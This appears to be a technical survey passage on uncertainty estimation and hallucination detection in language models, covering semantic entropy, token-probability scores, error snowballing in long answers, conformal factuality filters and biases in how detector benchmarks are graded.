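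One can correct a model's probabilities after training instead of relying on training to calibrate them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) does this in two steps. The first adds up the probabilities of phrases that express the same state. In a medical example, a model gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.40, but the total for an urgent case is still 0.60. The second step uses a formula fitted to other cases to convert the totals into probabilities of the actual states, which might change the 0.60 to 0.51.

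Dixon tested the method on two models, using reports on financial markets and simulated cases with known probabilities. The phrase probabilities were more informative than the confidence figures the models wrote when asked. Paraphrasing the evidence changed the results little, but its order still affected them.

The method needs a fixed list of possible states and reference probabilities for similar cases, which an open-ended biography doesn't supply. It also can't identify a confident error, because the correction gives a true answer and a false one the same result if their phrase probabilities are the same.

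### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often sampling fails in this way. They tested Llama 3.3 70B and three GPT models (5.4, 5.1 and 4.1-mini) on seven datasets, usually with ten samples per question. Among the questions that produced hallucinations, the share whose samples all fell into one meaning cluster ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA to 99 percent on a set of financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero when all samples fall into one cluster.

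The highest figures probably overstate how often the samples repeated exactly the same error, because Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by embedding similarity, not by entailment. Two summaries of one financial report could easily share a cluster even if they gave different profits. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) used a stricter count and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave identical outputs in all ten attempts for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on SQuAD. This count misses errors that the model repeated in different words.

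Token probabilities still helped in some of the single-cluster cases. Pawar and colleagues computed a score called TopK from the same $N$ samples:

$$U=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H_i+\mathrm{Var}_i(\bar\ell_i).$$

$H_i$ is the average token entropy of sample $i$, computed over the few candidate tokens the model's interface returns. $\bar\ell_i$ is the average log probability of the sample's tokens, so the second term is high when the model is much more confident in some samples than in others.

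Within the single-cluster cases, hallucinations had a higher median score than correct answers on six of the seven datasets and a lower one on SQuAD. The overlap was large, with 21 to 56 percent of hallucinations scoring below the median correct answer, depending on the dataset. A score unrelated to correctness would put about half of them there, so the signal was clear on some datasets and absent on others.

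The next table gives ROC-AUCs for GPT-5.1 over all questions, including those with several clusters. The combined classifier learns from labelled examples and uses both kinds of signal.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK | Combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| AmbigQA | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| SQuAD | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
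| Financial summaries | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Token scores helped most on the finance and law questions, where an error can be just the wrong year in an otherwise correct date. None of these methods beat guessing on the financial summaries. The combined classifier's result on SQuAD may not carry over to other tasks, because response length was the strongest predictor there.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across samples stayed as common or became more common as models grew. It also found that four representative detection methods all had clear difficulty detecting them.

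*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training models to give more varied answers, so that sampling reveals their uncertainty. One version trains on several equivalent answers to each question, and another rewards varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. This could work where the model gives a competing answer some probability but rarely produces it in a sample. If the model gives the competing answer almost no probability, more variety may only produce new wordings of the same error.

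### Errors that survive rephrasing

Repeating the same prompt tests only one kind of consistency. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also varied the wording of the question, the instructions and the sampling settings, without adding hints. They call an error a semantic illusion if any variation produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt.

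This definition is nearly the reverse of the one used by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a confabulation changes arbitrarily between samples. The two can still overlap. If a model gives a different wrong birthday every time, however it is asked, and never expresses doubt, its error is a confabulation in both senses. Below, an error is "persistent" if no variation produced the right answer or an expression of doubt, and "correctable" if at least one produced the right answer.

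Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table shows each error type's share of the errors and how often, on average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed it. In the last two columns, one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know".

| Type of error | Share | Missed | Share, doubt allowed | Missed, doubt allowed |
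|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable | 62% | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| Persistent | 36% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Never correct, but doubt expressed | 2% | 23% | 32% | 31% |

When the model wasn't invited to express doubt, detectors missed persistent errors about as often as correctable ones. Allowing it to express doubt moved most persistent errors into the last category. Detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained, though the rate varied widely between detectors.

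Kim and colleagues conclude that many hallucination detectors mainly detect expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination. Their labels make this conclusion less clear, because they classify a question as expressed uncertainty if the model expresses doubt under any variation. The original answer may still have been a confident error, and a detector that flagged it would have been useful.

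The correctable category may also include questions that a model answered correctly by luck rather than from stored knowledge. A model with a 5 percent chance of guessing correctly on each attempt will get at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts 40 percent of the time. For the median correctable question, Gemma answered 17 percent of the 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama answered 13 percent correctly.

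The division into correctable and persistent errors predicted which errors were easy to fix. Among the errors they detected, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30 percent of the correctable ones but only 4 percent of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20 percent of persistent errors. Of the uncertainty signals, those from a model's internal states detected persistent errors best, and those from its stated doubts detected them worst.

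### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Some confident errors occur even though the model can give the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that met three criteria. First, the model had to answer the question correctly in one greedy attempt and five samples. It then had to answer wrongly after a small change to the prompt. Finally, its confidence in the wrong answer had to exceed a threshold chosen to best separate right answers from wrong ones.

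Simhi and colleagues used two altered prompts. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a test, and includes a few spelling mistakes. The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers passed the threshold. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. With the child's prompt, about 20 percent of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 percent of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more confident.

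These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the base Mistral model's confident errors on TriviaQA under the two prompts. Of the questions that produced a confident error under at least one prompt, 28 percent did so under both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 5 percent.

The Alice and Bob prompt describes Alice as the smarter student and has the model answer as Bob, so a wrong answer may be a reasonable prediction of what Bob would write. The child's prompt doesn't have this possible flaw, and it also produced confident errors.

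Kim and colleagues would call these errors correctable, because the model answers the original question correctly. Repeating the altered prompt may not reveal them, but asking the question another way could. A detector that only resamples the same prompt would miss this evidence.

### What grouping by meaning discards

If every sample gives the same wrong answer, evidence of the error may appear earlier in the computation. Liang and colleagues describe four stages at which a method can measure uncertainty: the updates that the model's components add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities computed from it, and the resulting probability of each meaning.

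Each stage determines the next but can't be recovered from it, because different updates can add up to the same hidden state and different wordings can have the same meaning. So if a right and a wrong answer have the same distribution over meanings, no score computed from that distribution can distinguish them, though their hidden states might still differ. In one illustration, a model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong number, but its hidden state resembles those of uncertain answers.

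Liang and colleagues tested how much the earlier stages help. They trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct, starting with features of 20 sampled meanings and then adding information from the other stages one at a time. These are the ROC-AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Information available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
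| Token probabilities added | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Hidden states added | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Component updates added | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

For this model, hidden states helped most with confident errors on the open-ended questions in TriviaQA and PopQA. The gain was close to zero on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. It was also small for the other two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the base version of Qwen, at no more than 0.008 on any dataset. The slight drop on PopQA when the probe received component updates probably comes from fitting many features to limited data. The probe can't have lost information, since it still had all its other inputs.

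The theory describes what information exists at each stage, not how easily it can be used. The token probabilities over the whole vocabulary preserve nearly everything in the final hidden state except its overall scale. Liang and colleagues also isolated the part of the hidden state that has little effect on these probabilities. This part predicted correctness by itself but added almost nothing when combined with the rest of the hidden state. Hidden states may therefore help mainly because a probe can read them more easily than the probabilities, not because they contain much that the probabilities lack.

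A probe's ability to detect repeated errors also depends on what it is trained to predict. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy would learn to give these errors a low score, whereas one trained on correct and incorrect answers, like the entity probes described earlier, can learn other signs of error. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection of repeated errors with a probe that also uses a second model. This should help most when the second model doesn't make the same mistake, but the two models are more likely to share a misconception that is common in both their training data.

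## Where the methods fail on long texts

A detector can miss confident errors even in one-word answers. Long texts are harder still because the detector has to combine hundreds of token scores, each token's probability depends on everything written before it, and false claims tend to occur together.

### Adding up and averaging

Suppose every token in a text has probability 0.95. The product of the probabilities is 0.36 after 20 tokens and 0.006 after 100, although each token is just as probable as before. A detector that applies a fixed threshold to this product would therefore flag nearly every long text.

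Averaging removes this penalty but hides isolated low-probability tokens. If 99 tokens have probability 0.99 and one, perhaps a wrong year, has 0.1, the perplexity is 1.03, about the same as if every token had probability 0.97. With only 19 other tokens at 0.99, the perplexity would be 1.13.

Taking the highest token score keeps the doubtful year visible, but a longer text also contains more tokens that are surprising only because of the phrasing. If one token in a hundred is like this, the chance of at least one is 18 percent in a 20-token text and 63 percent in a 100-token text.

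Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured such length effects in translations, one-sentence summaries and solutions to maths problems. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole output rose with length. Perplexity and average token entropy, which divide by length, fell, so the division overcorrected. Translation quality mostly didn't depend on length, so for translations both trends were errors in the scores.

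The length correction fits a straight line that predicts the score from the length, $\hat u(y)=\alpha|y|+\beta$, and subtracts this prediction from the actual score to give $u(y)-\hat u(y)$. Suppose total surprisal is typically 2 bits plus 0.3 bits per token, which is 8 bits for 20 tokens and 32 bits for 100. A 20-token answer with 14 bits then scores +6, and a 100-token answer with 30 bits scores −2. The longer answer has the higher raw total, but the shorter one has the higher uncertainty score after the correction.

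Some length effects reflect real differences in quality, however. Longer maths solutions were more often wrong, and longer summaries were slightly better. For these tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, $\hat q(y)$, that predicts quality from length, and use $u-\hat u-\hat q$. Fitting this line requires some graded outputs.

The table shows the average gain in prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves when one discards the most uncertain outputs. The ratio is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

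| Score | Translation | Summaries | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average token entropy | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Correcting for length did not improve the probability of the whole output on maths, probably because its bias against long solutions already matched their higher error rate. Perplexity was biased towards long solutions, so correcting it helped. None of these tests used long factual answers. The correction makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but it can't show which token in a hundred-token answer was doubtful.

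### After a false statement

A model predicts each token as though everything before it were correct. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Truthfulness*, asked Gemma 7B which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States. Only the first token of its wrong answer, "Spanish", had a low probability. The remaining tokens looked certain, so the whole answer did too.

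Zhang, Press and colleagues named this problem "snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, the education of US senators and flight connections to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models began more than 95 percent of their answers with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT answered 40 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 17 percent correctly, and both then justified their wrong answers with false claims.

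For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, claiming that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor. In separate sessions, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues chose questions they expected a model to be unable to answer in a single step, so these results don't show how common snowballing is in ordinary text.

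### Snowballing in larger models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied ordinary long answers from 11 open models in the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and ran without a reasoning step. Claude split the answers into claims and checked most of the claims by searching the web. The paper then used a regression to estimate how the share of unsupported claims changed from the beginning of an answer to its end. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on 401 factual topics, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

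| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% |
| 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| 8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| 14B | 19% | 82% | 34% |
| 32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

The 32B model made fewer unsupported claims than any smaller Qwen3 model at both the start and the end of an answer, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. The relative rise over an answer grows with model size in large part because bigger models start from a lower rate. In models of 4B and above, the odds of an unsupported claim grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1 over an answer, with no steady trend across sizes. A rise towards the end also doesn't prove that errors cause other errors, because an answer may move from well-known facts to obscure ones.

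Pairs of consecutive claims give better evidence. To control partly for difficult topics, Chakrabarti looked at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. With Qwen3-0.6B, 74 percent of claims were unsupported after a supported claim and 80 percent after an unsupported one. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 29 and 50 percent. The ratio of the two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71, but the gap had already reached 20 percentage points at 1.7B and barely changed in larger models. Obscure facts may cluster within an answer, which would produce some of this pattern without any snowballing.

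Chakrabarti then compared each model with a larger reference model. For a candidate token $v$, let $\delta(v)=\log p(v)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(v)$. Averaged over the smaller model's own predictions, the squared disagreement has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})^2+\mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

The KL term is the average disagreement, and the variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement varies between candidates. In Qwen3-8B, token entropy rose from 0.57 nats just before the first unsupported claim to 1.39 at its first token, then settled at 0.63. Across four Qwen3 models, half of this jump disappeared within one token, while the jump in the standard deviation of the disagreement took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to shrink by half. A detector that uses only the smaller model's probabilities can't measure the disagreement. Four tokens is still a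 short span, so these results are more informative about errors within a claim than about errors several sentences later.

In an experiment on six models, Chakrabarti reduced the variance at selected tokens while keeping the average disagreement the same. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent, including a drop from 34.6 to 12.8 percent for Qwen3-8B. Increasing the variance didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, so changing the tokens in just any way probably isn't enough to produce the benefit. The tests on these models used only about 20 answers each, and the figures are for the best setting tried. The larger model's probabilities also guided every change, so the answers may reflect some of that model's knowledge.

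Changing only the words between two consecutive unsupported claims prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second errors. This is weaker evidence because Chakrabarti had selected cases where the second claim was unsupported, so regenerating that claim without changing the words before it might have worked as well. For Qwen3-8B, the change prevented at most 39 percent of second errors, while only half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are ordinarily unsupported.

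### Semantic entropy on the later errors

To test semantic entropy, Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt. An NLI model labeled each answer as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and the score was the entropy over these three labels. For Qwen3-8B, the score averaged 0.255 nats on the first unsupported claim and 0.167 on unsupported claims that followed directly. The drop was 28 to 34 percent across the four models tested, and the later errors outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one.

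The test doesn't establish Chakrabarti's claim that the detector is blind to these later errors. It leaves out supported claims, so it can't show whether the score still ranks false claims above true ones. The other answers start from the original prompt, not from the text containing the first error, so they don't share its false premise. The entropy may be low only because most of these answers don't mention the detail, since 25 neutral labels give a score of zero.

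### Carrying doubt forward

Vazhentsev and colleagues tried to repair token scores by estimating whether each token is correct without assuming that the previous one was. Let $q_i$ be the probability that token $i$ is correct and $p_i$ the model's probability for it. Then

$$q_i=p_i\,q_{i-1}+g_i\,(1-q_{i-1}),$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that the token is correct even though the previous one was wrong. If a first token has a 0.4 chance of being correct, and the next has $p_i=0.95$ and $g_i=0.1$, the next token's score is 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44 instead of 0.95.

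The language model doesn't supply $g_i$, so TAD trains a small regression to predict it from token probabilities and attention weights. In training, a token counts as correct if it appears in the reference answer, and one version also uses the similarity between the generated answer and the reference. TAD ranked best on average across three models and nine datasets, but on two sets of short questions, the plain probability of the answer often did as well or better.

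TAD also lost accuracy on unfamiliar data. On one-sentence news summaries by Llama 3 8B, its prediction-rejection ratio fell from 0.345 to 0.108 when the training data came only from other datasets. That was still better than the 0.038 for SAR, which needs no training.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* introduces RAUQ, a method without training. It starts from the observation that some attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention, usually focus on the previous token but do so less when the model writes something false. In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the most attention to previous tokens and computes

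$$c_i=\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_{i,i-1}\,c_{i-1},$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in token $i$ and $a_{i,i-1}$ is the attention weight. With $\alpha=0.2$, an attention weight of 0.5 and $p_i=0.95$, the confidence is 0.55 if the previous token had 0.9 and 0.31 if it had 0.3. The answer's uncertainty is the average of $-\log c_i$, taken from whichever middle layer gives the highest value.

RAUQ adds only 0.3 percent to the running time, and removing either the attention weight or the link to the previous token often made it much worse. But the influence of earlier uncertainty fades quickly. In the example, it is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 at each step, which leaves 1 percent after five tokens. RAUQ may therefore help within a name or a phrase, but it can hardly carry uncertainty about a profession into the next paragraph. For chat models, $\alpha$ is 0.9, so earlier uncertainty counts even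 less. Most of the errors to which RAUQ gave low uncertainty were common misconceptions.

Fan and colleagues ask about each claim in a separate session, which avoids the false premise instead of trying to model its effect. Their results also suggest how often a text differs from the model's answers to direct questions. In biographies, the models' estimates of how much their separate answers contradicted the text averaged 7 percent for GPT-4o and 32 percent for Mistral.

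### When the choice comes before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is then an average over every reasoning text $r$ that the model might write:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r).$$

The probabilities of the answer's tokens measure only how likely the answer is after one particular reasoning text. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes half the time that Dahl graduated in 1931 and half the time that he graduated in 1932, and the model then repeats its conclusion with probability 0.99. Whichever year it gives will look almost certain, though the overall probability of that year is about 0.5. Sampling the reasoning again, and not just the final line, would reveal this uncertainty.

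The token that determines which fact a model states may not state a fact itself. A token where the text could branch in different directions is sometimes called a forking token. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a college register lists Dahl in 1931, and the next word is "so" or "but" with equal probability. After "so", the model concludes that she graduated that year, while after "but", it adds that students received their degrees a year later. The 1 bit of entropy at this connective is the model's uncertainty about her graduation year. A stop-word filter would delete the connective, CCP would give it a score of 1, and an entity score would ignore it.

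But if both branches lead to 1931, the same entropy reflects only uncertainty about wording. To find out whether the branches lead to different answers, a detector has to continue both and compare the results, which loses the speed advantage of token scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reasoning first prevents snowballing. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models' error rates were zero on the senator questions, at most 10 percent on prime numbers, and at most 30 percent on flights. But about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then planned a route using the invented one. The error occurred during the reasoning, so a score for the final answer alone could easily miss it. These models date from 2023, and newer ones trained to reason at length may behave differently.

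### The chance that everything is right

Even when each claim's score is accurate, the chance that the whole answer is right also depends on how often the claims' errors occur together. If two claims each have a 0.8 chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 0.64 if their errors are independent. It is 0.8 if the errors always occur together and 0.6 if they never do.

Chakrabarti's results show how large the effect can be. Across all of Qwen3-8B's answers, 23 percent of claims were unsupported after a supported claim and 65 percent after an unsupported one. If these rates hold throughout an answer and each claim depends only on the one before, 60 percent of claims are supported. Two neighbouring claims then have these probabilities:

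| | Second supported | Second unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| First supported | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| First unsupported | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Assuming independence would give a 36 percent chance that two claims are both supported, instead of 46 percent. For ten claims in a row, multiplying the separate probabilities gives a 0.6 percent chance that all are supported, about a ninth of the correct 5.7 percent.

### Guarantees for a filtered answer

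Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid modelling this dependence by treating each answer as a single unit. Their method removes doubtful claims and guarantees a minimum probability that all the remaining claims are correct.

Suppose the target is 80 percent, and someone has labelled every claim in nine biographies. For each biography, the method finds the highest confidence score of any false claim, or zero if there is none. Sorted, these values might be 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. With $n$ biographies and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the value in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Here $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.7, and the filter keeps only claims that score above it.

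The guarantee follows from symmetry. If a new biography comes from the same source as the other nine, and all ten are ranked from lowest to highest by the score of their highest-scoring false claim, the new one is equally likely to land in any position. It has an 80 percent chance of landing in the first eight, in which case the filter removes all its false claims. This holds regardless of how the claims within a biography depend on each other.

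Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 hand-labelled answers from each of three datasets. One of their scores counts how many of five other answers contain the claim. Filtering with this score raised the share of fully correct biographies from under a third to about 80 percent, but removed around half of the claims. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed a birth date, a birthplace and three award nominations but kept the description of his career.

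The guarantee holds on average over prompts, so it doesn't apply to each answer separately. A filter could reach 80 percent overall by being right for 95 percent of famous people and 65 percent of obscure ones, if both groups are equally common. The share of correct answers also depends on the labelled examples. Across different random halves of the data, it had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

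An empty answer also counts as correct. If 40 of 100 answers are empty and 40 of the other 60 are fully correct, the filter meets an 80 percent target, but only 67 percent of the non-empty answers are correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured empty answers separately. They gave models a reference text for each question and found that high targets often left nothing useful in the answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for answers based on several rounds of search.

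Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the labelled examples don't match the answers being filtered. With examples written by GPT-4, answers from other models could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones sharply reduced the share of correct answers. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled examples restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. When false claims score as high as true ones, as a model's confident errors would, the threshold has to rise until it removes both.

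The guarantee should also fail when the length of the text changes. A long biography has more chances to contain a false claim with a high score, so a threshold based on short biographies will tend to be too low for long ones.

Reasoning needs a different guarantee because its steps depend on each other. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains, Mohri and Hashimoto check the truth of each claim separately. So their filter could keep a correct conclusion but delete the step that justifies it.

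## How detectors are scored and what distorts the scores

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) had a ROC-AUC of 0.57 in one test and 0.77 in another. A detector's score depends on how the test labels the claims, which answers it includes and which model supplies the probabilities, as well as on how good the detector is.

### Short answers in four languages

Dentan and colleagues built the MUCH benchmark to evaluate scores for single claims. It contains 4,873 answers and 20,751 claims in English, French, German and Spanish. The questions, about 200 per language, come from an earlier hallucination test, and each has a Wikipedia page with the answer. Four small open models answered every question at two temperatures: Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 8B and two Llama models, the 3B version of Llama 3.2 and the 8B version of Llama 3.1.

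A program splits the answers by starting a new claim wherever a stop word or punctuation mark follows an ordinary word. For example, it cuts "The first Carolingian king was Clovis" before "was". Splitting this way takes 0.2 percent of the time needed to generate the answers. Splitting with a language model takes at least as long as generation, and CCP's original run times didn't include that time. But the rule-based pieces average only four or five tokens, and many, such as "was Clovis", aren't true or false by themselves.

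GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 separately labelled each claim, using extracts from the Wikipedia page. Dentan and colleagues dropped every answer on which the two models disagreed about any claim. This removed about a quarter of the answers but 39 percent of the claims, because a long answer gives the models more chances to disagree. By the paper's totals, the dropped answers averaged 8.5 claims and the remaining ones 4.3.

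Two people then checked 200 of the remaining answers. Their agreement with the automatic labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for one person and 0.85 for the other. Their agreement with each other was 0.92, compared with 0.80 on a sample taken before the filter. The benchmark therefore has fewer ambiguous claims than ordinary answers do, and the automatic labels would probably match people less well on the answers the filter removed.

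| Method | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 0.639 | 124% |
| SAR | 0.746 | 0.603 | 22% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.591 | 0.5% |
| Likelihood | 0.732 | 0.574 | 0.5% |

About 30 percent of the claims in an average answer are false, so guessing would give a PR-AUC of roughly 0.3. CCP ranks the claims best, but it more than doubles the total time for a gain of 0.035 over token entropy. At 80 percent precision, it finds only 23.5 percent of the false claims.

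MUCH tests these methods on short texts. The prompt asked for very concise answers, which averaged 24.5 tokens even before the filter. The results therefore can't show whether any of these methods handles the problems described in the previous section.

### Few false claims, many false alarms

At a threshold where the best method in MUCH flags 10 percent of the true claims, it catches 48 percent of the false ones. If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are false, the share of alarms that are right is

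$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.48\,\pi}{0.48\,\pi+0.10\,(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 claims.

| False claims | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 144 | 70 | 67% |
| 100 | 48 | 90 | 35% |
| 50 | 24 | 95 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 99 | 5% |

The ROC-AUC is the same in every row, but when 5 percent of claims are false, four in five flagged claims are true. To reach 80 percent precision at that error rate, the detector would have to catch the same 48 percent of false claims while flagging only 0.6 percent of the true ones. So as models make fewer mistakes, a detector has to improve to keep the same precision.

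### When labels and scores share a bias

Most tests get their labels from a program, and its mistakes affect the results. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish mistakes that are unrelated to the detector's score from mistakes that are correlated with it.

Unrelated mistakes do limited harm. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share $b$ of those labelled right are really wrong. If the mistakes are random, the measured ROC-AUC is

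$$0.5+(1-a-b)\,(\text{true ROC-AUC}-0.5).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, a true value of 0.8 becomes 0.74. Every detector's score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the detectors' ranking stays the same apart from noise.

Grading errors that correlate with a detector's scores can change how detectors rank. Suppose a test has 100 long and 100 short answers, and half of each are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a detector that flags long answers has a true ROC-AUC of 0.5. Now suppose the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 correct long answers. This leaves 70 long and 50 short answers labelled incorrect, and 30 long and 50 short answers labelled correct. The detector's measured ROC-AUC rises to 0.60.

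Many uncertainty scores depend on length, including the probability of a whole answer and versions of semantic entropy that use that probability. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four question sets, and graded the same answers in seven ways. The methods' ranking changed with the grader. Answer length alone did nearly as well as real detectors when the grader compared words or embeddings, but it came last when a language model judged the answers.

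They also had four people rate each of 450 answers. The language-model judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed most closely with the human ratings. Santilli and colleagues recommend such judges, but warn that the same problem could return if one model both judges the answers and supplies the uncertainty score. A judge's preference for a certain writing style could also favour detectors that respond to style.

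### Grading by word overlap

Word-overlap grading penalises long answers. ROUGE-L combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the first share is 1/6, the second is 1, and the combined score is 0.29. This correct answer would count as a hallucination under a common threshold of 0.3. The wrong answer "9 March 1951" scores 0.67 against the reference "9 March 1941" and passes.

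*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared this kind of grading with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Switching to the judge lowered ROC-AUC most for perplexity on Mistral 7B's answers to real Google searches, from 0.852 to 0.584, which turned a seemingly strong detector into a weak one. The paper reports this as a 45.9 percent drop because it divides by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score gives 31 percent.

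The effect varied a lot between models. With Mistral, the average for semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.71. With Llama 3.1 8B, that average barely changed, and length-normalised entropy improved from 0.55 to 0.62 on the same model. In another test, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised a ROC-AUC from 0.852 to 0.964 under word-overlap grading, although the repetition added no information.

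Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected were wrong, compared with 74 percent of those the judge rejected. These figures exaggerate how often ROUGE-L fails on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many cases where the two graders disagreed.

The paper also found that length was a good detector even with the judge's labels. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for perplexity. This seems to conflict with the tests by Santilli and colleagues, where length ranked last. Refusals may partly explain this. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, and a polite refusal is usually longer than a name or a date, so length could detect refusals without measuring doubt about a fact.

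Other benchmarks treat refusals differently. MUCH counts them as correct, and OpenHalDet (discussed below) leaves them out. A detector that gives refusals high scores would gain on the previous benchmark, lose on MUCH and be unaffected on OpenHalDet.

### One model's text, another's probabilities

ChatGPT wrote the biographies in HalluEntity, but Yeh and colleagues scored them with other models' probabilities. Suppose ChatGPT gave Oslo and Bergen similar probabilities as Dahl's birthplace and wrote "Bergen". If Llama3-8B gives "Bergen" a probability of 0.9, the score doesn't reflect ChatGPT's uncertainty. A true statement can also be scored as uncertain just because Llama3-8B would have phrased it differently.

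CCP is especially sensitive to this because the word in the text may not be among the ten candidates it compares. In Yeh and colleagues' formula, a word that agrees with none of the stand-in model's candidates gets the highest possible uncertainty score, whether or not it is true.

MUCH scored each model's text with that model's own probabilities, while HalluEntity used a stand-in model. That difference probably explains only part of the gap between CCP's results on the two tests. Focus did much better than CCP on HalluEntity with the same stand-in model, though ignoring function words helped Focus.

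Another likely cause is the text that the NLI model received. Yeh and colleagues describe it as comparing each alternative together with the preceding context. In the developers' tests, which used no stand-in, CCP no longer outperformed raw probability when the NLI model received the whole sentence so far. CCP and raw probability also tie on HalluEntity. In MUCH, the NLI model received only eight tokens on each side of the word.

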